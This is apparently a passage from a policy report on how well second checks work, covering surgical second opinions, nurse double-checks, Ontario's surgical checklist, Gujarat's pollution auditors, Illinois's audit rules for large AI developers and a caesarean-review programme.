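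The table lists six of the eight states that reported a disagreement rate, from highest to lowest. The other two, New Jersey and Minnesota, ranked between Massachusetts and Colorado. The counts for Michigan and Massachusetts date from earlier in the 1980s.

| State | Operations reviewed | Paid for surgery after an objection | Among the four states with the strictest rules for checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
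| Michigan (10.6 percent) | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Washington | 2 | Yes | No |
| Wisconsin | 10 | Yes | No |
| Massachusetts | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | 27 | No | Yes |
| Oregon (0.59 percent) | All elective inpatient operations | No | No |

The states with short lists of operations had higher disagreement rates, as one would expect if officials began with the most doubtful operations and then added less doubtful ones. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 recommendations for operations such as hysterectomy, and second surgeons object to 20 percent. It then adds 9,000 recommendations for operations that surgeons rarely dispute, and they object to 2 percent of these. Objections rise from 200 to 380, but the overall disagreement rate falls from 20 to 3.8 percent, even though the second surgeons are as careful as before.

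Payment rules fit the pattern equally well. In the survey, the three states that refused to pay after an objection had the three lowest rates. If payment had nothing to do with the rates, there would be only 1 chance in 56 of that happening. But two of those states, Oregon and Colorado, also had the longest lists, so data from only eight states can't show whether list length or the refusal to pay mattered. Both probably contributed to Oregon having the lowest rate.

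The rules about who could act as a checker explain much less. Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey had the strictest. They required second surgeons to hold or be eligible for specialist certification, picked them from an approved panel, barred them from performing the operation and limited their business ties with the first surgeon. These four states ranked first, fourth, fifth and seventh among the eight, so strict rules didn't consistently go with high or low rates. Restrictions on business ties don't explain the spread either. Eleven of the fourteen states had them, and two of the three that didn't were Missouri and Tennessee, which reported no rate. At least seven of the eight reporting states therefore restricted business ties, yet Michigan's rate was eighteen times Oregon's. Independence may still matter. Missouri and Tennessee had no rules for checkers of any kind, and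 without their rates the survey can't show what happens when surgeons may send patients to a business partner.

Outdated lists were a problem, but they probably did not cause the low rates in Oregon and Colorado. Most states had chosen common and expensive operations when their programmes began, and some had not changed the list since the early 1980s. Surgeons may have come to recommend some of those operations less freely, while newer ones were not reviewed. Only seven of the fourteen states covered coronary bypass surgery in 1990, although McCarthy had told senators five years earlier that second opinions on it returned $25 for each dollar spent. However, Colorado had the second-lowest rate of the eight even though it was the only state that formally reviewed its list every year, and Oregon had no list.

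Self-selection and the choice of operations can thus explain much of the gap between 24 percent and 4.9 percent, but the exact share is unclear. Making the programme mandatory seems to have lowered McCarthy's rate from about 30 percent to about 16 percent. The further fall to 4.9 percent came with different patients, a different decade, longer lists of operations in some states, and payment rules that gave a few second surgeons a veto.

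### What an objection changed

A disagreement rate also mixes strong objections with mild ones. In New York City's programme, second surgeons did not confirm 25 percent of operations, but they firmly rejected only 8 percent. An operation counts as unconfirmed even if the second surgeon would only wait a few months or wants another test first, and the patient may well have it later. A forecaster who treated all 25 percent as needless would count about three times as many operations as the surgeons firmly rejected.

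Patients can also disregard an objection. About half did so in Michigan, and the HHS Office of Inspector General reported the same for Massachusetts and Washington. Michigan's 10.6 objections per 100 checks therefore prevented about 5 operations. Oregon's checks produced about one objection in 170, so they could have prevented at most 0.6 operations per 100.

Even Michigan's yield of 5 per 100 is probably too high, because a second opinion can also persuade a hesitant patient to have surgery. The Massachusetts evaluation, as Scott described it to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, counted both effects. Three percent of participants decided against surgery after a second surgeon objected, but 1.3 percent had an operation they would have declined without the programme, so the net reduction was 1.7 percent. If a similar share of Michigan's patients had surgery only because a second opinion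 supported it, the yield there would be about 4 per 100.

The 1.3 percent reduces the programme's savings but does not count against its medical value, because an operation that a nervous patient accepts after a second surgeon confirms it may be the right one. An evaluation that follows only patients whose second surgeon objected to the operation will miss this reduction in savings.

### The deterrence effect in Massachusetts

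The small net effect in Massachusetts is hard to reconcile with the size of the fall in surgery. Abt Associates found that the volume of covered operations fell by 20 percent. In a 1980 study of the programme, Paul Gertman and colleagues found that second surgeons rejected 7.7 percent of recommendations. Even if none of those patients had surgery, the rejections would not account for the whole drop.

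Second surgeons rejected 7.7 percent of the recommendations they saw, but some recommendations never reached them. Suppose there would have been 100 operations without the programme and there were 80 with it. If every rejected patient went without surgery, those 80 operations were 92.3 percent of the recommendations reviewed, so about 87 reached a second surgeon (80 / 0.923). At least 13 of the 20 missing operations therefore disappeared before any second opinion took place. Scott gave a larger total fall, 23.8 percent, and compared it with a net direct effect of 1.7 percent. On his figures, more than nine-tenths of the reduction was indirect.

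He attributed all of this to deterrence, but some of it may have come from patients dropping out when they had to make another appointment. California's Commission on Health and Safety and Workers' Compensation, or CHSWC (2007), cites earlier studies in which about a third of patients failed to complete a required second opinion, and notes that this accounted for a crucial part of the savings. The number of operations falls both when a surgeon reconsiders the medical case and when a patient gives up, but a patient who gives up may have needed the operation.

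The total fall in surgery is also uncertain. Abt's later estimates for Massachusetts ranged from 9 to 30 percent, and they depend on comparing surgery rates before and during the programme. The national rate of inpatient operations rose by 13 percent between 1978 and 1980, so a general decline in surgery does not explain the fall, but changes in Medicaid eligibility could have contributed.

Stronger evidence for deterrence comes from Washington State, which reviewed every request for an MRI scan of an injured worker until 1999. According to CHSWC, the state ended the programme because reviewers rejected only 2 percent of requests, and the review cost twice as much as those rejections saved. CHSWC estimated that requests immediately rose by about 19 percent for scans of the spine and 26 percent for the legs, with faster growth in the following years. The change for arms was less clear. Doctors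 had apparently been holding back requests that they thought reviewers might refuse, or that were not worth the paperwork.

These figures allow a rough check on the decision. For every 100 requests, the review cost as much as four scans and its rejections saved the price of two. If it also kept doctors from making 19 more requests, it saved the price of 21 scans, about five times its cost. This estimate assumes that all scans cost the same and that ending the review caused the whole jump in requests. It also counts every avoided scan as a benefit, although some of those patients may have needed one. Even allowing generously for these doubts, the 2 percent rejection rate was a poor measure of the programme's effect.

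McCarthy offered the Senate Special Committee on Aging similar evidence from Saskatchewan, where hysterectomies fell by more than half after a medical committee began monitoring the reasons for them, although nobody there had to obtain a second opinion. This evidence is weaker than Washington's because a province is most likely to appoint such a committee when its numbers are unusually high, so part of the fall may be regression to the mean. He also said that companies with mandatory programmes saw surgical claims drop by 10 to 18 percent from their earlier level. If that range is typical, the Massachusetts result was at the high end.

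### When a programme finds less because it worked

Michigan closed its programme in 1990. Officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that patients had ignored objections to surgery and that another state review system could do the job. The state used that system to examine hospital admissions, and found about 3 percent of the operations it reviewed to be medically unnecessary. Officials said that merging the two would save money and reduce confusion among patients and doctors. It would also let the state decide which treatments were up to date, whereas the second-opinion programme had relied on each consultant's knowledge.

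The officials' last reason was that physicians had become used to having colleagues review their decisions, which the officials thought partly explained why elective surgery had become less common. They concluded that second opinions had been the right response when the programme began, by their count eleven years earlier, but no longer were.

If they were right, the low yield of later programmes is partly a sign of success. A surgeon who has had several recommendations for hysterectomy turned down learns which cases a colleague will question and stops proposing them, so second surgeons confirm nearly every recommendation they review. Results from Wisconsin and Colorado fit this account. In 1981 Wisconsin claimed a return of $22 for each dollar spent, but by 1985 its programme only broke even. In Colorado, second surgeons rarely objected, yet rates of the two operations studied were lower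 in populations with a programme than in those without one.

Other explanations fit the same facts. Early evaluations, particularly Wisconsin's, may have exaggerated the savings. During the 1980s, insurers were introducing other kinds of review and new ways of paying hospitals, which could have discouraged surgery even without second opinions. Colorado's comparison covered only two operations, and the populations may have differed in ways that the evaluators didn't measure. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded only that the data were too limited to support a mandate, and did not treat success as an established cause.

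A state whose programme has a low yield can close it and keep the benefit if surgeons have changed their habits for good. If they are careful only because their recommendations are being reviewed, surgery will rise again after the closure, as MRI requests did in Washington. The state can find out which is true by suspending review for some operations or hospitals and tracking the number of recommendations for surgery. Michigan couldn't learn this from closing its programme, because hospital-admission review remained in place and could have deterred surgeons in much the same way.

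### Later programmes

In the same year that Michigan gave up its programme, Lindsey and Newhouse concluded that the value of these programmes was still unknown. Their criticisms of missing control groups and incomplete costs apply as much to the favourable studies from the early 1980s as to the disappointing ones that followed. The record therefore does not establish that the programmes first succeeded and later failed.

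McCarthy's later work allows a rough comparison over time. *Second Surgical Opinion Programs*, a 1997 study he helped to conduct, covered 5,601 consultations in a union's trust fund. Second surgeons did not confirm 9 percent of operations, about half the 18.7 percent in his first programme. The benefit for each dollar spent also fell by about half, from $2.63 to $1.34. The programme still paid for itself, although the people who calculated this believed in it. The rate still depended heavily on the type of operation. Second surgeons did not confirm 41 percent of plastic and reconstructive operations and 22 percent of gynaecological ones, so a programme limited to those would have reported a far higher rate with the same checkers.

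Results for spinal surgery have been inconsistent. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes two services that insurers started. After one began, operations fell by 29 percent, from 2.7 to 1.9 per thousand members over comparable two-year periods. During the other, they rose by 9 percent between 2008 and 2013. The review reports no control group for either comparison, so an underlying trend could have produced either result.

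In 2003 California gave employers and their insurers the right to challenge a recommendation for spinal surgery on an injured worker. Officials then picked a second surgeon at random from at least six near the worker's home. Employers therefore could not choose a sympathetic surgeon, but they still chose which cases to challenge. The state's Commission on Health and Safety and Workers' Compensation estimated that employers challenged 9 to 12 percent of operations. Second surgeons advised against surgery in 48.5 percent of the reports they filed during the first months.

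That is ten times the average in the Medicaid programmes, and case selection is an obvious reason, since insurers had a strong incentive to pick the most doubtful recommendations. Some surgeons may also have been predisposed to one answer. In a small sample, the commission's researchers saw signs that certain second surgeons approved nearly every operation and others almost none, so the outcome could depend heavily on which surgeon gave the second opinion.

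The researchers also had a natural comparison group, because the state rejected about half of the employers' requests on technical grounds, such as a missed deadline or the wrong form. The workers in those cases had received the same kind of recommendation and faced the same kind of objection, but their employers could not force them into the state's process. Among the workers who answered a survey about a year later, 65.2 percent of the 161 who went through the process had undergone surgery, compared with 63.6 percent of the 129 in the comparison group.

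Samples this small leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the process might have reduced surgery by nearly a tenth or increased it by slightly more than that. Only 36 percent of workers responded to the survey. Still, the result gives no sign of the large reduction that a 48.5 percent disagreement rate would suggest. Of the workers who received a negative opinion, 47 percent had the operation anyway. More importantly, 68 percent of the comparison group also got a second opinion, by agreement with the insurer, compared with 77 percent of those in the state process. A new law had also given insurers wider powers to review treatment. Because second checks were already common, California's programme had little to add.

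California's Commission on Health and Safety and Workers' Compensation (CHSWC) estimated that at least 29 percent of workers in the state's programme never completed the second opinion. The state had only 197 surgeons on its list, mostly in the large cities, and some rural workers had to travel more than 50 miles. Only 24 percent of workers who went through the process were back at work when surveyed, compared with 34 percent of the others, perhaps because the process delayed their treatment. The number of spinal operations on injured workers fell by about 20 percent from its 2001 peak, but the decline began three years before the first second opinion and did not speed up afterwards. A simple before-and-after study might still have credited the programme with the fall.

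The commission recommended abolishing the process or keeping it only for workers who wanted to contest a refusal. Timothy Rose, writing for a California law firm, says the state removed it from the labour code on 1 January 2013. Under its replacement, described in the California Senate Committee on Labor and Industrial Relations' *SB 863* (2012), an injured worker can ask independent doctors to review an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. The second check now covers only operations and other treatments that an insurer has refused, so a reviewer who disagrees with the first decision increases the amount of treatment.

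## Thoroughness of review in medicine checks, surgical checklists and audits

A few of California's second surgeons seemed to approve nearly every operation they reviewed. Their approval rates alone don't show whether they saw only sound recommendations or didn't look hard. Studies in hospital wards, operating theatres and factories give better evidence about thoroughness, because researchers watched the checkers at work or repeated their measurements.

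In the accounting rule, thoroughness sets d, the chance that a checker spots an error when there is one. That chance is itself a product:

d = chance that the checker examines the faulty item × chance that the checker then recognises the fault

A nurse who doesn't read the patient's wristband can't catch a mix-up between patients, and one who glances at it expecting a match may miss it too. If checkers in a pilot examine the faulty item 90 percent of the time and recognise the fault in 90 percent of those cases, they catch 81 percent of faults (d = 0.81). If both rates fall to 60 percent, they catch only 36 percent (d = 0.36), though the signatures on the forms may look the same.

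### Why checks get shallower as they spread

The plainest reason is that checkers have less time for each case. A checker with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, but one with 120 cases has only 4. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which nurses short of time chose to skip second checks when the risk seemed low or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. That may be a fair use of limited time, but errors that nobody expects then go unchecked.

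Checkers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Psychologists have studied this *low-prevalence effect* mostly in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent. At those rates, people doing 1,000 searches would find 465 of 500 targets when 50 percent of searches contain one and 7 of 10 when 1 percent do, so the number found falls 66-fold while the number of targets falls 50-fold.

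In a second-check programme, e and d therefore tend to fall together. When an insurer extends reviews to hospitals with few doubtful operations, its checkers encounter fewer errors and may also catch a smaller share of them. The laboratory figures only roughly indicate how much smaller, since reviewing a colleague's surgical recommendation differs from scanning a picture for a hidden object. But training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

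Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some think that people who rarely find a target start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Psychologists call this a criterion shift, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled experiments on how feedback affects it. Others think that attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. A programme might address the first problem by telling checkers what they missed, and the second by shortening shifts.

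According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling searchers how they had done. Planted errors of this kind can also measure a checker's thoroughness, but in the experiment they increased false alarms, which do the most harm where errors are rare. The failure of paired searching is a particular warning for second-check programmes, which rely on adding a second person.

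A pair can fail because the second person has seen the first one's answer. If a nurse says "that's five milligrams, isn't it?", her colleague has to notice a reason to disagree, which is harder than working out the dose afresh. Hospital researchers call this a *primed* check, as opposed to an independent one. (People are prone to accept a machine's answer in much the same way, a tendency known as automation bias.)

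The two people may also rely on each other. Suppose a nurse working alone makes an error in 1 dose in 100, and an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors. One error per 1,000 doses then gets through. If the checker instead accepts the stated answer half the time without checking it, she misses 55 percent of errors, and 5.5 per 1,000 doses get through. If the first nurse also relaxes because a colleague will check, and makes twice as many errors, 11 per 1,000 doses get through, slightly more than the 10 per 1,000 with no checker.

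Reliance of this kind is the opposite of the deterrence effect, because the prospect of review makes the first decider less careful. Which effect prevails probably depends on what the first decider stands to lose from being corrected. A surgeon whose recommendation fails review may lose the operation and some standing with colleagues, while a nurse whose colleague catches a slip at the bedside may lose nothing and may even be grateful.

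### Double-checking medicines

Children's hospitals have double-checked medicines for decades, with two nurses verifying the patient and the drug before one of them gives the dose. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) studied what this achieves in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, using observers who followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. All seven observers were qualified in nursing or pharmacy, according to *Let me double check or maybe let me not*, an account by the group's own research partnership, PCHSS.

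Where hospital policy required a second check, nurses nearly always did one, but rarely independently. Most checks were primed, and Westbrook and colleagues found that errors were no less frequent or serious in doses with a primed check than in doses checked by one nurse. The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An administrator who looked only at compliance would have seen nearly complete coverage and missed the lack of measurable benefit.

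Independent checks were so rare that the researchers had almost no way to test whether such checks work. They tested the hospital's existing practice, which differed from the one experts recommend.

When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to, errors were less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has noticed something odd, which gives the colleague a reason to look properly. But careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking. If nurses ask for help mainly with difficult doses, the comparison would instead understate the benefit. The result is consistent with the idea that a check works better when somebody wants it, but does not prove it.

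*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review by Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2020), found insufficient evidence that two nurses prevent more errors than one. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the review covered 13 studies, including two randomised trials and a third in a simulated setting. Only three of the 13 were of good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no difference, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. No study showed that double-checking reduced harm to patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's US government summary of the same title. Most of the studies that compared double with single checking also did not establish whether the checks were independent, so a disappointing result could mean either that independent checks don't work or that nurses didn't carry them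 out.

Second checks may take a lot of staff time even when they reduce errors. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. Its authors doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. If checking takes 107 hours per 1,000 doses, preventing those 0.86 errors would take about 124 hours per error. The checking time and error rates come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough estimate, and the time would be worth spending if the errors were dangerous enough.

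In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, argues that readers of Koyama's review shouldn't treat a shortage of good studies as a reason to give up independent checks used judiciously. The argument is sound for checking a few dangerous drugs properly, but it doesn't justify a rule that makes nurses check so many doses that almost every check is primed.

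*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff had made while ordering or preparing a drug and could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the faulty step but didn't notice the error. In the other 15, they apparently didn't check that step at all. The count may leave out errors that the nurses did catch, so it doesn't prove that the checks caught nothing. Resuscitation is also unusually hurried, so the results may not apply to routine nursing.

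Staff in another simulation, the *Opioid Room of Horrors*, identified or avoided a median of 6 of 8 planned hazards, but completed a median of only 1 of the 7 steps in a proper double-check. About half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30 percent completed any other step. Competent staff evidently don't always perform a full check, even when they are able to.

Recent reviews and surveys add little evidence on whether second checks prevent errors. Zhao and colleagues found 14 studies of why nurses do or don't follow double-checking rules. Interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medicine rooms all made the rules harder to follow, and often no second nurse was available. Four of the studies tested reminders, training or barcode systems. Adherence rose, but the evaluations were limited, and researchers in this field often count a recorded second check as adherence. A hospital could therefore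 improve its score by collecting more signatures without making its checks more thorough.

Survey data on second checks can easily mislead. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units and found that those where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. Units that did no second check had only 1.65 times the odds of units that checked every drug, a difference that chance could easily explain. If checks were preventing the errors, the units without any should have done worst. Perhaps units that single out high-risk drugs are also better at noticing and reporting errors.

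### The surgical checklist

A surgical safety checklist has the whole team do the second check. Staff pause at set points in an operation and confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure, which someone has usually settled already. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist at eight hospitals. Complications fell from 11 to 7 percent of patients, and deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent.

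Few safety measures have spread as quickly as the surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, report that Britain began a national programme within weeks, and that almost 6,000 hospitals were soon using the checklist or had expressed interest. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

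In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. All 101 hospitals that Urbach's group analysed had introduced one by that September. The group compared 109,341 operations from a three-month period before each hospital introduced its checklist with 106,370 from a three-month period afterwards, leaving gaps around the changeover.

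| Outcome in Ontario, adjusted for patient and operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71 percent | 0.65 percent |
| Any complication within 30 days | 3.86 percent | 3.82 percent |
| Unplanned return to the operating theatre | 1.94 percent | 1.78 percent |
| Readmission within 30 days | 3.11 percent | 3.14 percent |

Of these differences, only the fall in unplanned returns to theatre was statistically significant. A few complications became more common, including deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), though with so many outcomes some will change by chance. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after the change, and three had significantly more. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than the rest, though they might be expected to be the most enthusiastic.

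### What went wrong in Ontario

With more than 200,000 operations, the Ontario study was large enough to rule out a benefit as large as the pilot's, but it could have missed a smaller one. The odds of death after the change were 0.91 times the odds before it, with a 95 percent range of 0.80 to 1.03, which is compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more. Deaths in Haynes's hospitals had fallen by nearly half, and three earlier before-and-after studies together gave a ratio of 0.57, with a range of 0.42 to 0.76, entirely below the Ontario range.

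The Ontario study was not large enough to rule out a smaller reduction in deaths. If the checklist cut deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a study of that size would have had only about a 40 percent chance of finding a significant result. It would have needed around 290,000 operations in each period to have the usual 80 percent chance. A reduction of that size would have meant about 64 fewer deaths among patients in the second period. "No significant reduction" is therefore correct, but it doesn't mean that the checklist had no effect.

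Ontario's patients were at lower risk than those in the original study, since about 60 percent of the operations were day surgery and a fifth were on the eye. This explains why fewer patients died in both periods, but not why the relative fall in deaths was so small. Among inpatients, whose starting risk was higher than in Haynes's hospitals, deaths fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, a relative fall of about 8 percent, which is close to that for all patients.

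Most defenders of the checklist blame how hospitals used it. Ontario's hospitals had reported using it in 92 percent of operations in spring 2010 and at least 98 percent after that. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* relays doubts about such figures from Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in medical error who wrote the editorial that accompanied the study. There is good reason for doubt, because in most hospitals a coordinator on the staff decided whether a team had completed the list, and the hospital then published the score under its own name.

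The Ontario researchers raised the same possibility. They cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. Compared with before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death there were 77 percent lower for patients whose team fully completed it, 16 percent higher for those whose team completed part of it, and 57 percent higher for those whose team didn't use it.

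This is weaker evidence that thoroughness saves lives than it first appears. Skipping a checklist can't be much worse than never having had one, so a 57 percent rise must come largely from differences between patients. For example, surgeons have no time for a checklist when a patient is bleeding to death. Such differences also exaggerate the checklist's benefit in the cases where it was completed. Weighting each group's ratio by its share of patients gives overall odds of death for the hospital between 20 percent lower and 5 percent higher than before. Ontario's result is well within that range.

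Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the hospitals in Haynes's original study improved greatly even though their teams often left out checklist items. If incomplete use was enough to halve deaths there, it can't be the only reason for Ontario's result. The pilot hospitals may have changed in other ways at the same time, for instance by making it easier for junior staff to speak up. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or a much broader safety system. Ontario didn't require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used some educational programme or special measure to introduce the list.

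The checklist may also never have worked as well as the first study suggested. Staff at the pilot hospitals knew that researchers were studying them, and people often do better work when someone is watching. That study had no control group, and selective publication may have made the checklist look more effective in later studies. No randomised trial had yet shown a benefit when the Ontario study came out.

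The study provoked an unusually strong reaction. A group that included people who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada wrote, in a commentary published by Longwoods, that its methods and conclusions troubled them and that its publication might do patients a disservice. The original journal also printed letters, listed as Robblee, Weiser and colleagues (2014), *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. Haynes was among the writers, as were his fellow checklist researchers William Berry and Atul Gawande. One letter took up Leape's point about diligence. The critics knew more than most about how hospitals used checklists, but many had spent years promoting them. Urbach's group left the question open in the title of a later article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?*

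The smaller effect in Ontario probably has two causes. The pilot followed eight closely watched hospitals with no control group, so it likely overstated the effect. Ontario's hospitals graded their own compliance, so they likely overstated their thoroughness. Nobody can tell how much each cause contributed without observations of what Ontario's teams did. But forecasting the effect of a similar mandate doesn't require knowing this, because Ontario's results already show what happened when a government told ordinary hospitals to use a checklist and let them report on themselves. The best estimate from Ontario is about 9 percent fewer deaths, though the checklist may have had no effect. Planners have grounds to expect more only if they can pay for team training or outside observation.

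### Who pays the auditor

Outside observation also raises the problem of who hires the observer. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and sent the readings to the state regulator.

The audit scheme for polluting plants had strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a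 proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. At that price, auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees.
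- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors reported dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at only 7 percent of these plants, but the repeat readings found it at 59 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have written down plausible numbers that would cause no trouble.

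Repeat measurements make it possible to estimate d, the share of violations that checkers catch, which is unknown in most second-check programmes. Across all pollutants under the old system, 44.3 percent of the repeat readings were over the limit, compared with 15.5 percent of the auditors' readings. If all the violations that auditors reported were real, they caught about 35 percent of violations. Under the new system, the figures were 38.5 and 33.1 percent, so auditors caught about 86 percent. Both estimates are upper limits, because some reported violations may have been false. Duflo and colleagues report the change as an 80 percent fall in readings that wrongly showed a plant to be within the law.

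Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. Its auditors presumably had the same skills and equipment at both, so the improvement came from changing who hired them and whether anyone would check their work, not from using better auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each needs the others. If only fees rose, plants could still choose lenient auditors. Random assignment alone would leave auditors with too little money to do the work, and repeat visits would be less effective if auditors could still win contracts by being known as lenient. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the plants with the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped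 by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began. However, that was not a randomised comparison, and other things could have changed with the new year.

Honest reports also led factories to pollute less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if caught. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap extreme readings. Still, this deterrence effect was measured against a randomised control group, which none of the surgical programmes had.

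Gujarat's result comes from a pilot. Researchers ran the assignments and raised the money, and everyone knew that the scheme would last two years. Under a permanent version, plants and auditors would have longer to arrange side payments, and the colleges that repeat the readings might need checking too. The finding about the old system is more reliable, because that system had been running at full scale for more than a decade. Rules like those most Medicaid programmes had against ties between surgeon and checker would not have fixed the old system, because Gujarat's auditors were lenient even without a partnership with the plant, apparently in the hope of winning next year's contract.

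### Auditors under Illinois's AI law

A new Illinois law gives large AI developers much the same control over who checks them. The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, large developers of advanced AI models must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with the law's safety and transparency rules. California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

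The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the developer to retain the auditor and allows the developer to pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience with specialists in the safety of the AI models the act covers.

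| | Gujarat before the experiment | Gujarat's experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Level of the fee | Whatever the plant agreed to pay | Fixed, enough to cover the work | Not set, but may not depend on the result |
| Repeat checks of the auditor's work | None routinely | 20 percent of readings | None required |

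The ban on paying for a particular result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has one. Auditors also have few possible clients, because the law requires audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. One of the bill's sponsors expects small specialist firms and large international accounting firms to do the audits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Losing one of these clients could be serious for a small firm.

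Illinois has one safeguard that may partly make up for this. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with a description of the methods and the name of everyone involved, so outsiders can judge how thorough the audit was. They won't see trade secrets or security details, which the developer removes before publication.

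## Consultation in second opinions before caesarean section

A checker who spots an error still has to get the decision changed, and the term *a* in the accounting rule is the chance that this happens. The best evidence on *a* comes from a randomised trial in maternity wards, because the researchers recorded how often second doctors objected to a caesarean and how often the first doctor then dropped the plan.

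A second opinion is harder to get on a labour ward than before elective surgery. A patient advised to have a hysterectomy can take weeks to find a second surgeon, but a woman in labour may have only an hour or two. The second doctor is therefore likely to be a colleague who is already on duty and works with the first doctor every week.

### The Mount Sinai programme

Caesareans rose from 5.5 percent of American deliveries in 1970 to 24.4 percent in 1987, according to a 1990 review listed by Stanford Health Care. Near the end of that period Mount Sinai, an inner-city hospital in Chicago, set a target caesarean rate of 11 percent. Stephen Myers and Norbert Gleicher, who developed its programme, published the results in *A successful program to lower cesarean-section rates* (1988).

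According to Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Plan Reduces Use of Cesareans*, doctors had to follow set criteria for the most common reasons to operate:

- For slow labour, the woman had to have made no progress for at least two hours despite normal contractions. Doctors could make free use of oxytocin, a drug that can speed up labour.
- For fetal distress, the baby's heart rate and blood chemistry had to confirm the problem.
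- A woman who had already had a caesarean had to have the chance to try a vaginal birth. By the second year, 86 percent agreed to try.
- If the baby was in a breech position (not head first), doctors had to begin with a vaginal delivery.

Except in emergencies, a second doctor from outside the first doctor's practice then had to evaluate the patient. Nobody could charge her for the opinion, and a report had to go into her medical record. The department also reviewed every caesarean and tracked each doctor's rate with a computer program.

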